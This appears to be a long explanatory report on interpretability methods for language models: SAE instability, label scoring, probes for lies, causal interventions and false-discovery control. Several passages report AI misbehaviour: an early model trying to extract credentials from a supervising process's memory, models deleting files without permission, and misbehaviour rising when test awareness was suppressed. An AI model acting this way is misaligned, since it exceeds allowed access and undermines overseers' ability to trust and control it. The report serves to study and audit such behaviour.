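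Models can divide up other concepts in unexpected ways too. A researcher who trained a small language model on bacterial DNA hoped to find a single neuron for a certain 22-letter sequence, but instead found a group of neurons that each responded to one position in it. The model handled the sequence well without representing it as a single unit, so a failed search for one "sequence neuron" would have wrongly suggested that the model had not learned the sequence.

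Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest that a single probe can cover many kinds of lies if its training data is varied enough, although a probe that large may be combining several separate signals. Their probes are designed to detect statements that the model believes to be false. This concept is narrower than deception, because it excludes cases where a model misleads people with true statements.

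## How reliable are features found without labels?

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations can share fewer than half of their latents. SAEs also produce describable latents when trained on the activations of untrained networks. Latents that recur across training runs are more trustworthy. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire argued that a model's own neurons are readable enough to study directly, without learned dictionaries such as SAEs.

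### Why a dictionary is not unique

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping its latents' activity low, and different dictionaries can score exactly the same on both. Suppose a model represents the hour on a clock face as a point on a circle, using two of an activation's numbers. One SAE has three latents, pointing towards 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Another has latents for 2, 6 and 10 o'clock. The first represents 2 o'clock exactly by adding its latents for 12 and 4, and the second represents 12 o'clock by adding its latents for 10 and 2. Over all twelve hours, both reconstruct every activation perfectly, use 1.75 latents on average and have the same activity penalty. Yet the closest latents in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. Real models may contain such circles. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann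 and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a group of latents in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, forms a cycle for the days of the week.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives another reason. Without further assumptions, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If a model's features for recognising a test and for behaving cautiously were active on exactly the same texts, an SAE would probably learn one latent for both, and the latent's label might mention only one.

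### Splitting and absorption

The training loss can also be lower for a dictionary that matches the model's features less well. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose these six features are perpendicular directions of length one. A dictionary with one latent per feature describes a blue square as "blue" plus "square", for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations needs only its "blue square" latent, which points halfway between the two directions and is active at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both descriptions are exact, so the dictionary with nine latents has the lower loss, although the model has six features.

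In the larger dictionary, "blue" has split into three narrower latents. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a real case, when researchers trained a larger SAE, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

Absorption leaves the general latent in place but creates gaps in it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a latent for words that start with L, alongside one for the word "lion". Suppose "lamp" produces the activation (1, 0) and "lion" produces (1, 1), where the first number means "starts with L" and the second means "lion":

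| Dictionary | Description of "lamp" | Description of "lion" | Penalty for "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | First latent | Both latents | 2λ |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | First latent | Second latent only | 1.41λ |

The dictionaries are the same size and both descriptions are exact, but the lower one has a smaller penalty. Its first latent is active for "lamp", "ladder" and "letter", so a researcher would reasonably label it "starts with L". That label would be wrong for "lion", because the latent is inactive for that word. A latent labelled "deception" could likewise stay inactive during one kind of deception because a more specific latent had absorbed that kind.

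### Do two training runs find the same latents?

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on activations from one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, first by their encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and then by their decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

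The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with the penalty described at the start of this report agreed more with each other than TopK SAEs did, which keep only the *K* strongest latents. Earlier studies of small SAEs with the penalty had found more than 90% agreement.

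Unshared latents can still be meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, though many unshared ones also had good descriptions. The results show that no single SAE gives a complete list of what a model represents. They don't show that the unshared latents are false, because the second training run did not test them, whereas a large genetic study that finds nothing for a candidate gene has at least measured that gene.

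In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its latents don't match those of an SAE trained on more data. They trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full versions. But in one type of SAE, only 2% of latents matched the full version at 5 million activations, rising to 29% at 50 million. In another type, the match rose from 28% to 47%.

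They also prove that the dictionaries will converge as the data grow if several conditions hold, including that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of its latents. The clock example violates the uniqueness condition, so more data would not make those two dictionaries agree.

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents between them. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduced the reconstruction error, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if the error grew, the latent overlapped with those already in the smaller SAE. Latents with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for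 the phrase "make sure".

Larger dictionaries were more complete, but their latents often combined several simpler features. The researchers trained another SAE on the latent directions of a 49,152-latent SAE, to describe each direction as a combination of a few simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

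Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units, and researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Their evidence doesn't rule out such units, because the simpler directions explained only 55% of the variation in the original ones and came from an SAE, whose training also rewards merging and splitting features.

### How researchers write and score labels

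*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of the labelling procedure described earlier. GPT-4o mini wrote a short description of a latent from up to 15 passages on which the latent was most active. A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly.

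Researchers call this detection scoring. In a variant called fuzzing, a model sees text with particular words highlighted and judges whether the latent is active on them. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, a model predicts the latent's strength on every token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values.

A label can score well and still be incomplete. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If four-fifths of its active passages mention Socrates, the label "Socrates" will be right about 40 of the 50 active passages and all 50 inactive ones, for a score of 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues report the same average score for a fully trained SAE. Choosing test passages at random, instead of balancing active and inactive ones, doesn't help. If the latent is active on one token in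 10,000, a random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing no active ones, and such a sample can't show whether the label describes what activates the latent.

Labels can also be too broad. Suppose a label fits 90% of the passages that activate a latent and 10% of those that don't. It scores 0.90 on a balanced test. But if only one passage in 1,000 activates the latent, fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the label will activate it, and an auditor who relied on the label would be wrong about the rest.

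A latent may also track wording when its label describes meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same latents stayed active in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Common latents nearly always did. Rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active 65% of the time when the SAE kept the 32 strongest latents and 50% when it kept 128. Keeping more latents improved the reconstruction but left many of the rare ones close to the cut-off, where a small change in wording could turn them off. Some of those latents may be meant to track wording, so the drop doesn't always indicate a fault.

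Average label scores also hide differences in importance. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents accounting for the most activity were less interpretable than others and more likely to duplicate one another. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents produced 7.8% of all activity, even though the dictionaries had thousands of entries. Even an accurate label describes only when a latent is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that few latents have a consistent effect on the model's output.

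### Latents from untrained networks

Good labels are not enough to show that an SAE has found what a model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored the labels of 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were similar to those for the trained models.

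The labels may have been accurate. An untrained network still turns each token into a consistent list of numbers, so an SAE can learn a latent for a particular word, and the label "the word 'lion'" will be correct. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every occurrence of a token a new random list of numbers, no latent could track a word, and the scores fell to about chance.

In the trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, whereas in the random models latents at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. The experiment shows that a high label score isn't evidence of learned structure, but it gives no reason to think that all latents in trained models are artefacts. An abstract latent that responds to many different phrasings is harder to explain as an artefact than a latent for a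 single word.

### Known features and random baselines

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they had chosen. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The researchers gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents, then counted how many of the directions each recovered.

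When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although their reconstructions captured about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, and nearly all of those were among the most common features.

TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so this version of the problem was solvable. It may still be harder than the real one, because the number of active features was 20% of the number of values in each activation, compared with typically about 7% in the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B. The failure on rare features is more worrying for safety, because signs of a hidden objective may appear in very little of the text that an SAE learns from.

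On real activations, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed random. One kept every latent's decoder direction fixed at its random starting value. Another fixed the encoder weights. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the headline results for Gemma 2 2B:

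| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Best partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Variation captured by the reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is somewhat too strong. The table combines the best results from different versions of the baselines. The version that scored 0.69 at detecting concepts, which had fixed decoder directions, scored only 0.55 at changing facts. Across two models and three layers, ordinary SAEs captured significantly more variation than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, detected concepts significantly better in 21, and changed facts significantly better in 20.

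The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, which leaves considerable room to learn. But raising the required similarity to 0.95 lowered detection only from 0.66 to 0.64 and fact-changing only from 0.73 to 0.68. The small gaps mean that a good score on these measures is only weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

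### Hidden supervision and missing concepts

SAEs learn without labels, but researchers' expectations can still shape the result. Researchers choose the dictionary size, the sparsity setting and the type of SAE. If the latents look meaningless, they usually adjust these settings and retrain until the latents look sensible. The finished dictionary partly reflects what they expected to find, and there may be no record of those expectations. Flexible analysis had a similar effect in candidate-gene studies. Expectations can also shape the result through the choice of training text, as with the SAEs that had a good latent for refusal only after training on chat conversations.

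This also limits what an auditor can conclude from a missing latent. A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, but the number of concepts a model might represent has no obvious limit. If an auditor finds no latent for deception, the model may have no such feature. But the SAE may also have been too small, split the feature into pieces that nobody recognised, or happened not to learn it in that run. With SAEs, the auditor can only check by changing the training setup and training again, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Researchers can't use probes to prove that a concept is absent either, but they can train one with little compute and measure how often it misses labelled examples.

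### More stable dictionaries

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the unstable latents matter less. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different random start. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

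Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. The unstable latents from different runs covered largely the same region of activation space, much as the two clock dictionaries cover the same circle with different latents. The researchers then built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often. These SAEs were more stable, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

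An auditor could therefore train several SAEs and trust mainly the latents that recur. Those latents would be more credible, but the auditor could also discard the one they are looking for. Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance on ordinary text, where a latent for a rare harmful behaviour would hardly affect the average. More runs don't guarantee that such a latent will appear. If it has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, there is about a 60% chance that it will appear in none of ten runs.

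Recurrence also doesn't show that a latent is correct. The training objective rewards absorption, so the same gap could appear in every run, just as the same ancestry confound can appear in every genetic study of similar populations. TopK SAEs recovered known artificial features best, even though they agreed less from run to run than SAEs with a penalty.

Other researchers have tried changing how SAEs are trained. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which training SAEs on text the model had generated made them more consistent. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps latents active when text is paraphrased, and the share of rare latents that survived rose by 8.8 percentage points. Such changes reduce instability, but none has produced a dictionary that researchers can treat as the list of features the model uses.

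### Ordinary neurons as fixed units

A more radical reply is to stop learning dictionaries and study neurons instead. Neurons are part of the model and don't depend on an SAE's random starting point, so two laboratories could test the same neuron. Researchers had turned away from neurons because so few seemed interpretable. In a 2023 OpenAI project, only about 1.7% did, even by the project's most generous measure.

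In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this impression was mostly mistaken. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped produce the early evidence for superposition, including an image model's circuit that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to its architecture, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

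His preliminary estimates for language models come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90% of these sets have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things grew from one use to a related one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

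*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published on 10 November 2026, provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model in the same family. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model relies mostly on strong activations. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a language model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they reversed 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

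The 95% figure has the same weakness as other label scores, because random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates a neuron. The replacement test is more demanding, since a vague description would not predict how strongly a neuron fires on each token. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which would be difficult if their descriptions were wrong.

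The opposing view is the superposition hypothesis. Zhang and Wang, who are not replying to Goodfire, restate it and conclude that a neuron's activity can't show which concept is present. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions, but argue that most have only a few, which the surrounding circuit can distinguish. Their evidence is strongest for strong activations. Weak activations may have little effect on average but still matter for a rare behaviour.

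If the Goodfire results hold for other models, they would solve the problem of dictionaries that change from run to run, but they would not guarantee that every concept has its own neuron. A model could represent deception through a combination of many neurons, each accurately labeled as something else, and an auditor who read every label could still miss it.

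## Does a feature that tracks a behaviour also cause it?

A feature that tracks a behaviour does not necessarily cause it. A probe can predict a behaviour accurately, and an SAE latent can have an accurate label and recur in every training run, even if the model uses neither to produce the behaviour. Researchers usually find features by association, looking for activity that rises and falls with a behaviour across ordinary text. They then often intervene on those features, for example by steering the model or by ablating a latent (setting its activity to zero). Several 2026 studies found that association poorly predicts the effects of such interventions, but interventions can mislead too.

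*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example from preliminary work at Anthropic. The researchers asked a model what colour grass is. Two features were active at the same point in the prompt, and both seemed to represent green, judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature mainly fed into later features for numerical colour codes. When they asked for green's code instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

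### What Guo and colleagues estimate

Guo and colleagues call the quantity that researchers need the *intervention attribution*. Let *h* be the model's activations on a prompt, F(h) the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(h) the change that the intervention makes to the activations. The attribution is:

α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

The gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast the output changes as each number in the activations changes. Suppose the gradient on one prompt is (0.2, 0, −0.1), and ablating a latent changes the activations by (−1, −3, 0). The predicted effect is 0.2 × (−1) + 0 × (−3) + (−0.1) × 0 = −0.2. The large change to the second number adds nothing to the prediction because the gradient for that number is zero. Researchers can compute the whole gradient for a prompt in one backward pass through the model, which developers also use in training.

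The main example uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method scored latents by how well their activity predicts the answer's probability, and selected 39. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability (to 0.353), but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. In standardised units, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

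The example is only an illustration. Guo and colleagues chose it after their main analysis, by a rule limited to cases where attribution had done better, and only one case qualified. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the lower-ranked latent raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014 and 0.007.

### Why observation leaves the effect undetermined

Suppose the first number in an activation, x₁, varies across the observed prompts, but the second, x₂, is always 1. The output might equal x₁, or it might equal x₁ + 5(x₂ − 1). Both formulas give the same output on every observed prompt, so every correlation, difference of means and probe will be the same too. But adding 1 to x₂ has no effect under the first formula and raises the output by 5 under the second. If the second formula had −5 in place of 5, the same change would lower the output by 5.

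Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Unless the average edit lies entirely within the directions in which the observed activations vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In their data, about 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions, partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. Activations from eleven prompts can vary along at most ten directions, while the models' activations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at each position, so more prompts would cover more directions.

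The proof applies to any method that only observes activations and outputs, whether it uses a probe or an SAE. It doesn't apply to gradients, which researchers can compute because they have the model itself.

### Three reasons for the gap

To compare association with intervention, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe that predicts the output from a latent's direction, and multiply its slope by the average size of the edit. They prove that the difference between this prediction and the attribution is always the sum of three terms. Each of these toy cases isolates one of them:

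| Activations on natural prompts | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Curvature |
| Two numbers that are always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Edit and sensitivity vary together |

In the top row, the probe draws a straight line between two points on a curve that is steeper at those points. In the middle row, the probe attributes the effect of *x₂* to *x₁* because the two always change together on natural text, but *x₂* stays fixed during the intervention. The same error can occur when an SAE splits a concept across several latents that are active together. In the bottom row, ablation makes its largest change on the prompts where the output is most sensitive, which the probe doesn't account for because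 it uses only the average change.

The bottom row also shows a weakness of attribution. Setting the activation to 0 actually changes the output by −1 on half of the prompts and by 0 on the others, for an average of −0.5, which matches the probe's prediction. Attribution extrapolates from the slope at the starting point, so it is reliable only for edits small enough that the slope stays roughly constant.

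### Results on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one SAE at one layer. The 11 tasks included naming capitals and adding numbers. All prompts in a group had the same task, answer and length. Without this restriction, the probes would mostly have learned differences between answers and lengths.

They first steered the models by small steps along the latents with the largest probe slopes. Attribution predicted the direction of the effect for all 380 combinations of latent and task. The probe's predictions were typically 130 to 400 times too large. Depending on the model, 21 to 50% of them had the opposite sign from the attribution.

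When they then ablated single latents, gradient predictions had the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probes. The probes scored below chance partly because each one read only the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Probes that read an average over the whole prompt mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still disagreed in sign with the attribution for 16 to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the type of average.

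Larger interventions were harder to predict. When the researchers steered by five times a latent's maximum natural activity, the real effect differed from the attribution by more than half for 65 to 74% of the latents the statistical method had selected. The gradient could also get the direction of the effect wrong when they ablated ten latents at once. On the prompt about Italy, it predicted that the answer would become more likely, but the answer's probability fell from 0.622 to 0.562 with one set of latents and to 0.593 with another. A researcher who plans a strong intervention therefore has to test it at full strength.

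Besides its small groups of prompts, the study had only 23 combinations of latent and task in its main analysis of Llama, and none of its tasks involved deception or another safety-relevant behaviour.

### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a case more relevant to AI safety. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and applied a truth probe, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed 18% of the model's answers, so the direction affected behaviour.

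They then ranked SAE latents in two ways: by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 latents on each list had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The researchers ablated sets of 16 latents and measured the effect on the answers and on the probe:

| Latents ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
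|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 18% | 0.40 |
| Random | 1% | 0.00 |

Guo and colleagues used gradients differently, so the poor result for sensitivity does not necessarily contradict theirs. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by the gradient alone, ignoring how active they were. Ablating an inactive latent does nothing, however sensitive the output would be to it. Attribution multiplies the gradient by the size of the change in the latent's activation, so an inactive latent scores zero.

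Removing the latents changed which word the model chose but did not make it honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The main results come from one layer of one model.

### A warning feature with two roles

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case where a feature's label was a poor guide to its effect. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials, so it searched the system for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a supervising process. An SAE latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

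In the system card's analysis of this behaviour, suppressing the latent reduced the search for credentials, because the model no longer considered that route and tried ordinary means. Strongly amplifying it also reduced the search, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model became more aggressive when Anthropic blocked such features, but the system card's analysis reports no such result.

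Anthropic explains that the feature represents both a dangerous action and the idea that it is bad. Amplifying the feature slightly can make the action more salient and therefore more likely, while amplifying it a lot can trigger a refusal. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour, and stronger amplification led mostly to refusals. The blog's explanation, that the model needs the feature to recognise an action as a security risk and avoid it, fits the refusals but omits the feature's role in making the action more likely.

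Intervening on a feature sometimes confirms that it influences the behaviour it tracks. Anthropic found that vectors for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Amplifying vectors such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made these actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. But Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during training, so a result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

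### From a variant to a mechanism in genetics

Geneticists similarly still have to show, after a genome-wide association study (GWAS), that changing a variant has the expected result. The obvious label for a variant can also describe its mechanism poorly, as "unsafe and risky code" did for the latent. For example, some obesity variants lie in the gene FTO but act on another gene, IRX3.

Research on sickle cell disease went from a genetic association to a treatment. Genome-wide studies linked variants in the gene BCL11A to levels of fetal haemoglobin. Adults normally produce little fetal haemoglobin, but it can compensate for the faulty adult form. Laboratory experiments then showed that BCL11A suppresses fetal haemoglobin, and that the variants lie in a stretch of DNA that controls the gene in developing red blood cells. Disrupting that stretch in patients' own blood stem cells raises fetal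 haemoglobin, and regulators first approved a treatment based on this in 2023.

This took more than fifteen years, while an interpretability researcher can ablate a latent in seconds. But the quick test can be harder to interpret, because ablation and steering can produce activations that no text would produce. When geneticists swap one version of a variant for the other in cultured cells, they get a sequence that some people naturally carry.

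### How interventions mislead

An ablation can make an important component look irrelevant. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, removing just one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. An auditor who ablates a latent for a hidden objective and sees no change could make the same mistake.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a model that was recalling facts, another layer increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect and noisy compensation for individual attention heads in several models.

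*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation for some of these results. Suppose component A adds 4 to an answer's score, and component B subtracts a quarter of whatever A adds, which leaves 3. Removing A also stops B's subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. B was already acting as a counterweight to A, but the smaller drop can look like B compensating for the damage. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives an object, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed pattern were counterweights. The difference matters to an auditor because a real backup can keep a behaviour going after the ablation, while a counterweight only makes the effect smaller than expected.

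An intervention can also produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. One intervention that researchers often use, activation patching, copies part of the activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. Suppose an activation's first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers don't use it. The second number is always 0 on ordinary text, but changing it would affect later layers. Patching from a true statement into a false one, along the direction that weights both numbers equally, changes the false statement's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0. The direction therefore seems to carry the information about truth that the model uses, although the model never uses it on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2024, but other researchers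 dispute how to interpret them.

Controls can rule out some of these problems. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, misbehaviour increased. Anthropic also tried vectors with irrelevant meanings, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. These had smaller or non-significant effects, so the increase was probably not just a result of disturbing the activations.

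### What authors should disclose

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers often report the effect of an intervention without explaining why it identifies the cause. Identification assumptions are the conditions that have to hold for that conclusion to follow. For activation patching, they include that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. For SAEs, they include that the latents match the model's own features and don't break down into simpler ones, which the experiments by Leask and colleagues call into question. Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

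1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

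None of the ten papers they examined had a section of this kind, but the ten were not a random sample. They report the same result for a set of 30 papers, which is much weaker evidence because the people who coded that set saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

In the case of the credential search, anyone who says that the "unsafe and risky code" latent causes refusals would have to state, under these rules, that they are assuming artificial amplification of the latent has the same effect as its natural activity. There is some reason to doubt this, because the latent was naturally active throughout the search and the model continued searching.

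## How can false discoveries be controlled, and what counts as a replication?

Corrections for multiple testing can keep chance findings rare, even in a scan of thousands of latents. But they don't remove associations caused by a confound, and larger text samples make those associations easier to detect. Researchers therefore also need to compare their results with those from untrained networks and from the text alone, and to run replications that change more than the sample of prompts.

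### How many latents pass by chance

If a researcher tests all 32,768 latents of an SAE and none is related to the behaviour, about 1,638 would still be significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05. With 100 texts and latents that vary independently, the strongest correlation with the behaviour would be about 0.4, which could look convincing. The Bonferroni threshold for this many tests is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

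That is stricter than necessary for a shortlist that someone will test again. For a shortlist, researchers often control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this in three steps:

1. Choose a target rate *q* and sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank *k* a limit of *q* × *k*/*m*.
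3. Find the lowest-ranked p-value that is within its limit, and select that latent and all those ranked above it.

Here are the six smallest p-values from a test of ten latents, with a target of 5%. The other four are above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
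| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.030 | No |

The procedure selects the top four latents, including the one at rank 3, whose p-value exceeds the limit for that rank. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would select six, and a Bonferroni correction would select only one.

The cut-off becomes more lenient as the number of strong results grows. If a scan of 32,768 latents selects 300 at a target false discovery rate of 10%, the cut-off is about 0.0009, 600 times as lenient as Bonferroni. Up to about 30 of the 300 would be false on average. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but latents can be correlated in other ways.

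### Tests that nobody counts

Researchers usually run more tests than they correct for. Suppose a researcher tries ten layers, three ways of choosing token positions and five prompt wordings, and tests every latent in dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents. That is about 37 million tests, even if the researcher reports only one combination. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how such choices multiply in experiments on AI systems, and argues that researchers should register them in advance.

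Probes involve similar choices. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first picked the five best layers for one type of probe, then compared three types of probe and three ways of choosing tokens on those layers, a total of 45 combinations. The paper discloses this search, so readers can allow for the advantage it gives the winning design on the data used to choose it.

The wording of the prompts used to build a probe can reverse a study's conclusion. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Each probe direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher on such probes. Noël wrote 36 pairs of wordings and applied each to the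 same four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and both published results fell within the range Noël found.

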